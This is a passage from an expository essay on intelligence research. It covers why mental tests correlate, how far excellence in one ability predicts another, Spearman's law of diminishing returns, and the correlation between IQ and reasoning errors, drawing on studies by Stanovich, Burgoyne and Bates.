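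The result is hardest to reconcile with process overlap theory, which implies that gains in attention should have spread to other abilities. But the children may have learned the particular tasks without getting much better at controlling attention in general. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and some measures of other abilities were unreliable, so it could easily have missed the small amount of transfer that mutualism implies.

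### Networks against factors

Researchers have also compared the accounts by fitting different statistical models to the same scores. A psychometric network has no general factor. Each test is a point, and a line joins two tests if they still correlate after controlling for all the others. Researchers compare it with two versions of the factor model. In the higher-order model, which is closest to Jensen's view, *g* affects the broad abilities and these affect the tests. In the bi-factor model, the kind that Holzinger and Harman fitted, *g* affects each test directly.

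Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, note that the bi-factor model outperforms the higher-order model in more than 90 per cent of direct comparisons. For the Wechsler adult scale, networks fit better than either. To find out why, they generated 1,000 artificial data sets from each of the three models and fitted all three models to every one. Data from a network reproduced the results found with real scores, but data from a bi-factor model did not. Kan and colleagues conclude that a network is a plausible source of the real scores, and that *g* may be a useful summary, just as "general health" sums up a person's condition without causing it.

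The higher-order model's poor record is evidence against the simplest common-cause account. The success of networks is weaker evidence for mutualism, because the lines in a network are correlations, which a common cause can produce even if no ability influences another. In the four-test example, any two tests still correlate 0.25 after allowing for the other two, so a network analysis would join all four even if *g* caused every score. The network that McGrew and colleagues drew from the fourth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson battery gave a central place to working memory and the control of attention, which fits process overlap theory and mutualism equally well.

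In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, research notes begun in 2010, Shalizi accepts that correlations alone cannot distinguish Thomson's model from a factor model. He suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. If a few factors determine performance on many tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, whereas thousands of independent elements would impose no such restriction. He leaves this idea for someone to work out and is not certain it would work.

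### What each account implies outside the tests

If separate abilities helped one another grow, the link between a technical skill and everyday judgement depends on how much each improved the other during development. A teenager who learns to check a proof may also learn to check a salesman's figures. But most of the benefit is limited to the ability that improved, so an adult who spends twenty years becoming a better mathematician should expect to become only a little better at decisions about money or people.

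In Thomson's model, judgement correlates with test scores to the extent that both use the same elements. Suppose a test uses 500 elements from a pool of 1,000. If judgement also uses 500 elements at random from that pool, the two correlate at 0.5. If half of the elements behind judgement lie outside the pool, because they involve things no test measures, such as noticing when someone is lying, the correlation falls to 0.25. The same general factor would appear in every battery in both cases, so finding it consistently doesn't show which case is real.

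Process overlap theory implies that high scorers have an advantage in decisions that demand a lot of attention, such as comparing five mortgages with different fees. The advantage should shrink when the decision is easy to follow but requires specific knowledge or skills the person lacks, because good control of attention cannot replace them.

A common cause would be the strongest reason to expect competence to carry over from one task to another, but how much carried over would still depend on how strongly everyday judgement loads on *g*. If that loading were 0.5, judgement would correlate 0.39 with the Woodcock–Johnson mathematical problems. Spearman overlooked this when he proposed that only people above a minimum level of general intelligence should be allowed to vote, because he thought stupid people could not exercise political judgement. Shalizi points out that in Spearman's own theory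 every activity has a specific factor as well as a general one, so Spearman should have asked for a test of political judgement.

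## How much does excellence in one ability tell us about another?

Psychologists can disagree about why mental tests correlate and still agree on what a correlation lets them predict about one person. The prediction depends on the size of the correlation, not its cause, and requires assuming that the two traits have a joint normal distribution.

### From a correlation to a person

Measure two traits, A and B, in standard deviations from the average, and call the correlation between them r. A person's standing on B then splits into a part that follows A and a remainder that has nothing to do with A. The first part accounts for r² of the variance in B, so the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². This gives two formulas:

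expected B = r × A

spread around expected B = √(1 − r²)

About one person in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations above average on a technical ability. One estimate of the correlation between intelligence and resistance to reasoning errors is 0.54. If technical ability and everyday judgement are correlated that strongly, the best guess for the judgement of someone at the 3-standard-deviation level is 0.54 × 3, or 1.6 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 95 per cent of people. Judgement among people at that level varies around this guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.54²), or 0.84. Average judgement is 1.6 ÷ 0.84, or 1.9, of these smaller standard deviations below the guess, so on a bell curve about 3 per cent of them would have below-average judgement. If the correlation is only 0.2, the best guess falls to 0.6 standard deviations above average and the share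 with below-average judgement rises to 27 per cent.

For a person 3 standard deviations above average on A:

| Correlation | Expected B | Spread | Chance of being below average on B | Chance of being at least as high on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.54 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.60 | under 0.01% | 16% |

The spread in B shrinks slowly as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.54, knowing A exactly moves the best guess for B a long way but removes only 16 per cent of the spread. Someone who has watched the brilliant mathematician lose money to two frauds has better evidence about the mathematician's judgement than the formula gives.

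The table also shows why anecdotes are such poor evidence. In a country with 50 million adults, about 67,000 are at least 3 standard deviations above average on a given ability. If that ability correlates 0.54 with judgement, about 1,300 of them have below-average judgement. If the correlation is 0.2, about 17,000 do. Either group is large enough to supply many anecdotes about exceptionally able people with poor judgement.

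### Why the tails come apart

A person's expected score on B is a fixed fraction of their score on A, so the gap between the two grows as the score on A becomes more extreme. A one-in-a-million scorer on A is 4.75 standard deviations above average. If the correlation r is 0.5, their expected score on B is 2.38 standard deviations above average, which is still very good, but about 8,700 people in a million would beat it. They have about a 1 in 330 chance of also being one in a million on B, and the same chance of being below average on B.

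Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives examples from sport. The players with the fastest tennis serves on record were not the best players of their time, although a fast serve helps. One possible reason is that too much of a helpful trait can do harm, as when a very tall basketball player loses agility. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but that the gap between having the most of a trait and performing best would appear even without them.

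The argument uses an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, two traits that are unrelated there. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. They are probably near average in conscientiousness, and with only ten of them nobody is likely to reach +2. But there are more than 400 people above +3 in intelligence, and about ten of those should be above +2 in conscientiousness as well. Their total of 5 beats the 4 of the typical genius. The richest person in this world is therefore unlikely to be the cleverest, even though extra intelligence always helps. (Lewis's text attaches a fall from +4 to +2 to an R-square of 0.5. That fall requires a correlation of 0.5, which is an R-square of 0.25.)

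Something similar happens even within a single field. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on world-class scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. According to its abstract, reprinted in *Science Study on Top Performers* (Farrelly, 2025), exceptional young performers and adult world-class performers are "largely two discrete populations over time". If the best young performers in a field are mostly not the best adults in it, we have little reason to expect the best mathematicians to be the best judges of character. Regression to the mean may not fully explain the finding, because the review also links early success to heavy practice in one discipline.

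### The absent-minded professor

Because of regression to the mean, people who are brilliant in one field tend to be less exceptional outside it. Regression doesn't explain the stronger belief that brilliance and good sense work against each other, but selection effects can create that impression.

Suppose that technical ability and everyday judgement are unrelated in the population, and that a university admits the top tenth of people on the sum of the two. Among those admitted, the traits correlate −0.71, because people with less ability need better judgement to get in. Those admitted with average ability are, on average, 2.2 standard deviations above the public in judgement. The average for everyone admitted is 1.2, but for those three standard deviations above the public in ability it is only 0.2, so the most brilliant members look a full standard deviation less sensible than their colleagues.

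This can happen even when the traits are positively correlated. With this rule and a one-in-ten admission rate, traits that correlate 0.5 in the population correlate −0.33 among the people admitted. The correlation among those admitted is positive only if the population correlation exceeds 0.71.

The explanation works only if judgement counts towards admission. Universities do reward people who meet deadlines and get on with colleagues, but surely less than they reward research. Selection on ability alone would weaken the correlation through range restriction but not reverse it. The explanation also covers only comparisons among professors. In the example, only 5 per cent of the people admitted have worse judgement than the average member of the public. If professors were more absent-minded than everyone else, there would have to be another cause, such as a habit of thinking about their research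 during everyday tasks.

There is little sign that high ability brings a general disadvantage of this kind, though the evidence here concerns mental health, not judgement. *High Cognitive Ability and Mental Health* compared adolescents who scored in the top 2.5 per cent on an ability test with their peers and found them at least as well adjusted. Students whom others had identified as gifted were worse adjusted. The label may do harm, or adults may be more likely to have children assessed when they are struggling, which would be another selection effect. *The Mad Genius Stereotype* adds that lay people tend to see the gifted as a separate kind of person, whereas research finds differences of degree. Regression and selection are enough to explain the familiar stories, and the stereotype has weak support as a claim about professors in general.

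### Are abilities less closely linked at high levels?

All of these calculations use one correlation for everyone, but Spearman suspected that the correlation varies with ability. He found lower correlations between test scores among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs, and in 1927 he proposed the law of diminishing returns, which holds that *g* matters less to test performance as ability rises. If control of attention is a bottleneck, as process overlap theory holds, people with good control would differ mainly in their specific skills.

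The traditional method is to split a sample into high and low scorers on one test and compare how strongly the other tests correlate within each half. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. The first principal component of seven other tests explained 43.6 per cent of the variance among low scorers and 36.2 per cent among high scorers. If all the correlations within each half were equal, they would be about 0.34 for low scorers and 0.26 for high scorers.

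Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that both correlations between tests and loadings on *g* fall as ability rises. But many of these studies could share the same flaw, so their number offers only limited reassurance. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the Law-of-Diminishing-Returns*, objected that supportive studies tended to compare people with IQs below 78 with everyone else, and to use tests that barely distinguished among more able people. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, showed that the traditional methods can easily produce the pattern, or its reverse, as an artefact.

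Test difficulty is one way this can happen. If a vocabulary test is too easy, able people all score near the maximum, and real differences between them disappear from the marks. Their vocabulary scores then correlate weakly with everything else. Tucker-Drob (2009) demonstrated the problem with simulated data and avoided it in two ways. The first was to use Rasch scores, which take the difficulty of each question into account so that a given gap in score means the same thing at every level. The second was to fit a curve to the whole sample in place of a split:

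score = constant + λ₁g + λ₂g² + remainder

A negative λ₂ means the curve flattens, so an extra unit of *g* adds less to the score at high levels of *g*. Tucker-Drob applied this model to data from 6,273 people who took the third edition of the Woodcock–Johnson battery and still found diminishing returns.

*Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence (2022)* reviewed 51 later studies with sound methods and 264,300 participants, and found mostly supportive results. In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan (2025)*, Moritz Breit and colleagues found the effect at all ages in 4,129 Germans who took Wechsler tests, with the largest effects in young adults. In *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower*, Petrova (2026) points out that these tests omit some abilities, including auditory processing.

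The results for children are less consistent. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, split British twins into low-scoring and high-scoring halves at ages seven, nine and ten. The first component was stronger in the low half every time, but the difference was mostly too small to be significant. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, fitted curves to the scores of 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. Of 34 estimates of λ₂, 26 were negative, six were indistinguishable from zero and two were positive. Both positive estimates came from the first round of testing, when the children had just started kindergarten.

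The best estimate of λ₂ is −0.046 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028), from *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age*, a meta-analysis of the original data from 29 samples totalling 42,207 German children and adolescents. The slope of the curve is λ₁ + 2λ₂g. If scores are in standard deviations and a test has a loading of 0.7 at average ability, the slope is 0.88 for someone 2 standard deviations below average on *g* and 0.52 for someone 2 above. Someone 3 standard deviations above average would have an expected score of about 1.7 on that test, compared with 2.1 if the relationship were a straight line. Such samples contain few people that far above average, so the figure of 1.7 is an extrapolation.

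Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose scores suffered to different degrees from illness, low motivation or confusion about the language of the test. Such problems can lower all of a person's scores together, which makes tests look more closely linked among low scorers. The simulated data could also meet the newer criteria for diminishing returns, so the newer methods don't rule out this explanation. Diminishing returns are probably real, but some of the measured effect may come from people who were ill or not trying.

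### Children who are exceptional at mathematics

Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 to follow highly able American children. It gave twelve-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam with separate mathematical and verbal sections. In *Top 1 in 10,000*, Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed 320 children who had scored at least 700 on the mathematical section or 630 on the verbal section before turning thirteen. Only about one child in 10,000 reaches either threshold. In four out of five of these children, the two scores differed by more than a standard deviation, a profile the researchers called tilted.

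| Group | Children | Average mathematics score | Average verbal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger in mathematics | 185 | 729 | 473 |
| Stronger verbally | 73 | 556 | 660 |
| Balanced | 62 | 719 | 632 |

The regression formula largely explains the gap of 256 points, so the gap is weak evidence for a special mathematical mind. Children in the wider talent search, who were roughly the top 3 per cent for their age, averaged about 430 in mathematics and 370 verbally, with standard deviations of 85 and 75 and a correlation of about 0.55. The mathematical and balanced groups together averaged 727 in mathematics, or 3.5 standard deviations above the talent-search average. Their expected verbal score is therefore 0.55 × 3.5 = 1.9 standard deviations above average, or 514 points, and their actual average was 513.

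Predicting mathematical scores from verbal scores in the same way gives 603 for the verbal and balanced groups. The actual figure was 631, partly because some of the balanced children qualified through mathematics alone. Neither comparison suggests that extreme talent in one area lowers a child's ability in the other. Even in verbal ability, its weaker area, the mathematical group scored 1.4 standard deviations above the average of an already selected group.

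Children's abilities look equally uneven in other samples selected for one outstanding score. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes a study by Benbow and Minor of 144 precocious thirteen-year-olds. Of these, 106 qualified in mathematical reasoning alone, 20 in verbal reasoning alone and only 18 in both. The mathematical group did better on spatial ability and non-verbal reasoning, and the verbal group did better on general knowledge.

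Pupils' abilities look more even in samples chosen more broadly. Almulhim, Aljughaiman and Alfaiz (2026), in *Beyond the Total Score*, sorted 5,146 Saudi pupils whom schools had nominated for gifted programmes into groups with similar scores in four areas. The groups differed mainly in overall level. The top group showed a clear peak only among the oldest pupils, in mathematical and spatial reasoning. This is consistent with the American results. Scores in the four areas correlated between 0.40 and 0.66, which is high enough for overall level to dominate in a broad group but low enough to allow large gaps in children picked for one extreme score. The statistical model also made groups that differ in overall level more likely, because it was designed to find groups within which the four scores were unrelated, and such a model tends to divide a strong common dimension into levels.

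The tilts predicted what the children went on to study. By age 23, 69 per cent of the mathematical group in the American study had pursued undergraduate degrees in mathematics, engineering or the physical sciences, compared with 29 per cent of the verbal group. The figures for the humanities and arts were 8 and 42 per cent. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* summarises later results from the project, in which the sum of a child's two scores predicted adult income and education, while the difference between them predicted the field. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) found no evidence for "multipotentiality", the idea that gifted people could do equally well in almost any career.

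The two halves of the SAT are similar, since both are timed reasoning tests with right answers. Everyday judgement is less like mathematics than verbal reasoning is, so the gaps between people's mathematical ability and their everyday judgement should be larger.

### People who are exceptional at several things

Good decisions also depend on traits that are not abilities, such as carefulness and calm. *The number of exceptional people* (Gignac, 2025) used correlations from earlier meta-analyses to simulate 20 million people and estimate how many combine high intelligence with high conscientiousness and emotional stability. Conscientiousness and emotional stability correlated 0.42 with each other, but intelligence correlated only −0.03 with conscientiousness and 0.07 with emotional stability.

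About 16 per cent of the simulated people were at least average on all three traits, and 0.94 per cent were at least 1 standard deviation above average on all three. At 2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for giftedness, the figure was 85 people per million, and at 3 it was one person in the 20 million simulated. If the traits were unrelated, about 12 people per million would reach the 2-standard-deviation threshold on all three, so the correlations make the combination more common, but it is still very rare. About 23,000 people per million reach that threshold on intelligence, and only one in 270 of them also reaches it on the other two traits.

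These figures assume that the bell curve holds far from the average, and Gignac regards them as upper bounds because any further requirement would lower them. The correlation of −0.03 is more useful for judging a specialist than the figures for rare combinations. It means that slightly more than half of highly intelligent people are less conscientious than average. A gifted mathematician is therefore about as likely as anyone else to sign a contract without reading it carefully, if that depends on conscientiousness alone.

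## Do people with high test scores make fewer reasoning errors?

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for decades that intelligent people commonly reason badly in ways that intelligence tests do not reveal. A gifted mathematician who signs a bad contract, for example, may have been careless, but may also reason badly about contracts. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which later funded his research, Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" in 1993. It means a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence, much as dyslexia means a difficulty with reading that low intelligence does not explain.

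*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) challenges the assumption that IQ tests cover thinking itself. Critics of the tests usually leave that assumption alone and object that the tests ignore motivation, empathy or social skill. Rational people hold beliefs that fit the evidence and choose actions that serve their goals, and no common IQ test measures either directly. Stanovich and West accept that IQ tests would still measure rationality well indirectly if the abilities behind rational thinking largely overlapped with those behind IQ scores. Their case therefore depends on how strongly rationality and IQ scores correlate.

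### Capacity and the inclination to use it

Many psychologists divide thinking into two types. Type 1 processes are fast and automatic, while Type 2 processes are slow, require attention and can override an automatic answer. The handbook chapter *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) presents Stanovich's three-part model, which divides Type 2 further. The autonomous mind consists of the Type 1 processes. The algorithmic mind is the capacity for deliberate computation, such as holding several possibilities in memory and comparing them. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions, and it determines whether the person uses that capacity.

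If a shop offers a $100 warranty on a washing machine that has a 5 per cent chance of needing a $400 repair, the autonomous mind makes the buyer feel comfortable about being covered. The algorithmic mind can work out that the expected repair bill is 0.05 × $400, or $20. But a buyer will not do this calculation, however easy it is, without first wondering whether the price is fair, and cannot do it without having learned to multiply a cost by its probability. Stanovich calls such learned rules and strategies mindware.

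On this account, an IQ test mainly measures the algorithmic mind. The examiner tells people to do their best, and the questions clearly take effort to answer. The questions seldom suggest a tempting wrong answer, so people rarely have to notice that their first thought needs checking. The model therefore predicts that intelligence will help most when people can see that a problem is difficult and know the rules for solving it.

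### Four reasoning problems

Most research on rationality uses problems in the tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, behind common errors. Four of these problems appear often, and they differ in what they require of the person solving them.

The best-known example comes from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. Together a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but people need the inclination to check an answer that feels right.

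In the Linda problem, people read a description of Linda that fits a feminist activist, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, but it cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. To answer correctly, people have to know this rule and apply it even though the description suggests the other answer.

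Base-rate problems depend more heavily on knowledge. In the version that Stanovich and West give, a virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance of infection is:

chance of infection = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.02

The most common answer is 95 per cent. Someone who doubts that figure still has to know how to combine the rarity of the disease with the accuracy of the test, and they won't learn how just by reflecting on the problem. An easier version replaces the test result with a stereotypically male description of one person picked at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men.

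In the psychologist Peter Wason's card-selection problem, people see four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose the cards that would test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has an even number on the other". Nearly everyone picks A, and many also pick the 4. The 4 cannot break the rule, whatever is on its back, but the 7 would if it had an A on its back. To solve the problem, people must look for evidence against a claim while keeping track of several possibilities.

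### Why single tasks correlate weakly with intelligence

Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on reasoning tasks, including tests of probability, hypothesis testing and scientific reasoning. Intelligence would then account for 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in performance. Stanovich and West also point out that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. This shows that high ability does not prevent the error, but finding out how much less often able people make it would require comparing them with everyone else.

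Correlations of this size probably understate the relation, because short reasoning tasks are poor measures. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies that measured 41 biases in individuals. Of the 78 studies that used more than one question per bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. The reported reliabilities were mostly above 0.70, the usual standard, but some were very low. Reliability estimates for the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because one has already put money, time or effort into it, ranged from 0.03 to 0.76.

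If a bias task has a reliability of 0.35, an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and the underlying traits correlate at 0.54, the observed correlation will be 0.54 × √(0.35 × 0.9), or 0.30. University samples usually lower it further because students' intelligence scores vary less than those of the general population. Stanovich and West argue that correcting for both unreliability and this restricted range still leaves room for large gaps between intelligence and rationality, which is true of any correlation near 0.5.

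Stanovich and West found that framing effects, base-rate neglect and errors on Linda-type problems were largely independent of intelligence in experiments where each person saw only one version of a problem. They found the same for anchoring, in which an irrelevant first number pulls later estimates towards it. To test for framing, for example, researchers might tell half the participants that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, and the other half that 400 of the 600 will die. The two descriptions are equivalent, so any difference between the groups' choices is a framing effect. Researchers then check whether the difference is smaller among people with high test scores.

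When people read both descriptions, those of high ability are more likely to notice that they match and so choose consistently. People can't make this comparison in a between-subjects experiment, where each person reads only one description. Kahneman remarked that "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment". For example, a patient normally hears a surgeon describe the risks of an operation once, in one set of words.

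This is a stronger reason than any low correlation to doubt a brilliant specialist's everyday judgement, since it suggests that ability helps mainly after something has alerted people to a trap. It should be treated with some caution, because detecting a change in the size of a group difference takes far more participants than detecting an ordinary correlation. Berthet and de Gardelle also cite experiments in which showing people both versions did not reduce the bias, and in which people who saw both could not work out what the researchers were testing. Seeing both versions may therefore alert people less than the argument assumes.

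### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published *The Rationality Quotient*, a book that introduced a rationality test with 20 subtests, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking or CART. Ritchie (2017), in a review of the book, drew attention to a result that sat awkwardly with its argument. Total scores on the CART correlated 0.695 with a short composite of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. Squaring this gives 48 per cent of the variance. (Ritchie also writes that the two share over two-thirds of their variance, which confuses the correlation with its square.)

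Scores on the CART and a few word tests correlate at 0.695, nearly as strongly as scores on different full-scale IQ tests (about 0.8). Ritchie expected this correlation to rise with a fuller intelligence test and a correction for measurement error. For example, if both totals had a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation would be 0.77.

The high figure for the total does not contradict the low figures for single tasks. When researchers add up many tasks, the peculiarities and errors of each tend to cancel, while whatever they share accumulates. If *k* tasks each correlate *r* with intelligence and *c* with one another, and all have equal spread, their total correlates with intelligence as follows:

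correlation of total = k × r ÷ √(k + k(k − 1) × c)

If 20 tasks correlate on average 0.35 with intelligence and 0.25 with one another, their total score correlates about 0.65 with intelligence. Stanovich and West's weak correlations are therefore close to what one would expect from the individual parts of a test whose total correlates strongly with intelligence.

Among people 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 13 per cent would be below average on a single task that correlates 0.35 with intelligence, but only about 1 in 500 on a total score that correlates 0.695 with it. If everyday decisions behave like these tasks, intelligence is a poor predictor of whether someone will handle a particular decision well, but a much better predictor of their record over hundreds of decisions.

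Ritchie also complained that the book does not test whether the CART predicts anything that an IQ test would not. The book says that it is not concerned with this question. But psychologists easily assume that a test with a new name measures something new, and the only safeguard is to show that it improves predictions. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the rationality quotient* (2017) describes a partial check from the book, in which a 38-point version made of the probability and scientific reasoning questions helped predict scores on the rest of the CART, even after allowing for cognitive ability and open-minded thinking. This shows that rationality tasks share something that a short word test misses, though not whether it matters outside the CART.

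### A latent correlation of 0.54

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested whether the gap between intelligence and rationality would remain after correcting for measurement error. They gave 331 people aged 18 to 35 ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention, and four rationality tasks. Only half had been to college, so range restriction was less of a problem than in most earlier work.

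Participants did worse on the rationality tasks than they would have by guessing. They averaged 0.74 correct out of ten card-selection problems, where picking two of the four cards at random would have given 1.67, and 2.33 out of seven Linda-type problems, where a coin toss would have given 3.5. When a stereotype conflicted with the base rate, they chose the answer that fitted the base rate 37 per cent of the time. Lack of ability would produce scores near chance, so scores well below chance mean that the tempting answers misled participants, as they were designed to.

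Burgoyne and colleagues found a latent correlation of 0.54 between a rationality factor and a general intelligence factor. When they fixed the correlation at 1, the model fitted significantly worse. General intelligence accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in the rationality factor.

Burgoyne and colleagues then fitted a bi-factor model with *g* and a separate factor for the rationality tasks. The separate factor remained, and they took this as evidence that the tasks share more than *g*. This result adds little to the first finding, because it follows from it almost arithmetically. The base-rate task loaded 0.57 on the original rationality factor, which correlated 0.54 with *g*. Multiplying 0.57 by 0.54 gives an expected loading on *g* of 0.31, and multiplying it by √(1 − 0.54²) gives an expected loading of 0.48 on the separate factor. The bi-factor model has exactly these loadings,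 and the other two tasks match to within 0.02. The two models also fitted the data about equally well.

Control of attention, which includes the ability to suppress an automatic response, accounted for part of the overlap. Working memory correlated 0.44 with rationality, but the correlation was no longer significant after adjusting for attention control. The same adjustment reduced the correlation between rationality and reasoning with new material from 0.56 to 0.32. These results fit process overlap theory. But attention control and reasoning correlated 0.93 until the researchers dropped one of the attention tests, so the data can barely separate the two.

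On one of the four tasks, which used problems like the one about the virus, people with higher intelligence scores gave answers further from the correct one. Stanovich and West found the same in 1998. Some questions left out the false-positive rate or gave it in a confusing form, which may have misled the more careful readers. The scoring may also have rated people who partly understood a problem below people who guessed. On a question about a skin cancer test, the correct answer was 67 per cent. Someone who ignored all the figures and guessed 50 would be 17 points out, whereas someone who used the test's accuracy of 99.5 per cent but forgot the base rate would be 32.5 points out.

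Burgoyne and colleagues left this task out of the rationality factor. This is defensible, but it makes rationality look more coherent than it was across the full set of tasks. The remaining tasks had reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.69. After correction for unreliability, the base-rate and Linda-type tasks correlate 0.54 and 0.52 with a standard test of pattern reasoning, so unreliability explains most of why they seemed only weakly related to intelligence. Card selection correlates only 0.26 after the same correction. Hardly anyone solved the card problems, so they cannot rank people well.

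### Is the Cognitive Reflection Test a mathematics test?

The psychologist Timothy Bates reached the opposite conclusion from Burgoyne and colleagues. Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that Bates analysed data from 1,570 people in an Australian study of identical and fraternal twins. They had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test as well as tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning, and letter and number patterns. According to RiotIQ's *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary by a company that sells an IQ test, Bates compared three models, in which rationality is separate from intelligence, partly overlaps with it, or falls entirely within it.

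The third model fitted best, and adding a separate rationality factor did not improve the fit. Bates told Dolan that the Cognitive Reflection Test is "a great little IQ test". A commenter in the forum thread *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability* reads the test's loading on *g* from Bates's diagram as 0.70, which would be close to the 0.78 loading of the applied mathematical problems in the Woodcock–Johnson battery.

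Bates also found that rationality scores were strongly heritable and that much of their overlap with intelligence was genetic. As with the tests behind *g*, shared genes do not show that rationality and intelligence are one ability.

The choice of test limits the conclusion more seriously. Burgoyne and colleagues asked whether different rationality tasks share something apart from *g*. A study with only one rationality test cannot show whether they do, because anything apart from *g* that the test measures will look like a peculiarity of that test. Bates's result is good evidence that the Cognitive Reflection Test measures intelligence well, but weak evidence about how people handle base rates, framing or the search for contrary evidence, none of which the test covers.

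The Cognitive Reflection Test is also closer to a mathematics test than most rationality tasks are. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) reports an adversarial collaboration on this issue, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that the test measures only mathematical ability, while Frederick, who created it, thought that it also measures the tendency to stop and think.

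In one study, 4,407 people took a reflection test of eight bat-and-ball-type questions, which have a tempting wrong answer, and answered eight equally difficult mathematics questions that do not. In one reflection question, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Two-thirds of people said that the hammer costs $30, and 26 per cent gave the correct answer, $15. Scores on the reflection test had a latent correlation of 0.88 with scores on the mathematics questions. But they had the same latent correlation with scores on a set of trick questions that needed little or no mathematics.

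When Meyer and colleagues used the mathematics and reflection tests together to predict other scores, the mathematics test was the better predictor of basic numeracy, with a standardised coefficient of 0.51 against 0.22. A coefficient of 0.51 means that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on that test, and the same on the other, is predicted to score about half a standard deviation higher on numeracy. The reflection test was the better predictor of scores on the non-mathematical trick questions, with a coefficient of 0.46 against 0.12. It also better predicted disbelief in the paranormal, rejection of meaningless but profound-sounding sentences, and choices about risk and delay. The result for risk and delay is weak evidence about good judgement, because the researchers gave points for whichever options high scorers had preferred in earlier studies.

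Meyer and colleagues then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again. If people had failed only because they didn't stop to check, they should have corrected most of their mistakes. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so they corrected fewer than a quarter. Online participants may not have tried very hard the second time, but many probably lacked the capacity or knowledge to solve the problems. The people who did correct themselves best fit Stanovich's account of unused ability.

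Another complication for the three-part model is that able people may have no wrong first answer to override. Burgoyne and colleagues cite an experiment by Valerie Thompson and others in which people with higher intelligence scores more often gave the right answer as their first, fast response. Practice can make a rule of probability automatic, so that a high scorer avoids the error without being unusually reflective, though presumably only on the kinds of problem they have practised.

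### Why the estimates differ

The results look contradictory until one compares what the researchers measured.

| Source | Measure of rationality | Measure of ability | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanovich and West | Single reasoning tasks | Intelligence tests | 0.20 to 0.35 | 4 to 12% |
| Burgoyne and colleagues | Three tasks, corrected for error | Ten tests, corrected for error | 0.54 | 29% |
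| Ritchie, on the CART | Total of 20 subtests | Three word tests | 0.695 | 48% |
| Bates | Cognitive Reflection Test | General factor from several tests | 0.70 | 49% |
| Meyer and colleagues | Cognitive Reflection Test, corrected for error | Mathematics test, corrected for error | 0.88 | 77% |

The correlation rises when researchers reduce measurement error, either by applying a statistical correction or by combining more tasks. It also rises when the rationality measure involves more mathematics. Burgoyne and colleagues' three usable tasks required almost no calculation, and they gave the lowest of the four larger figures. In a 2007 study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, a set of decision-making tasks correlated 0.61 with pattern reasoning and 0.50 with reading comprehension, both in the same range.

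On laboratory problems, people with high test scores do make fewer reasoning errors. A reasonable summary of the latent correlation between intelligence and rationality is 0.5 to 0.8, so Stanovich's early description of the two as nearly unrelated holds only for particular tasks and designs. A weaker version of his claim that they are different things still holds, because intelligence leaves most of the variance in rationality unexplained at a correlation of 0.54, and about a third at 0.8.

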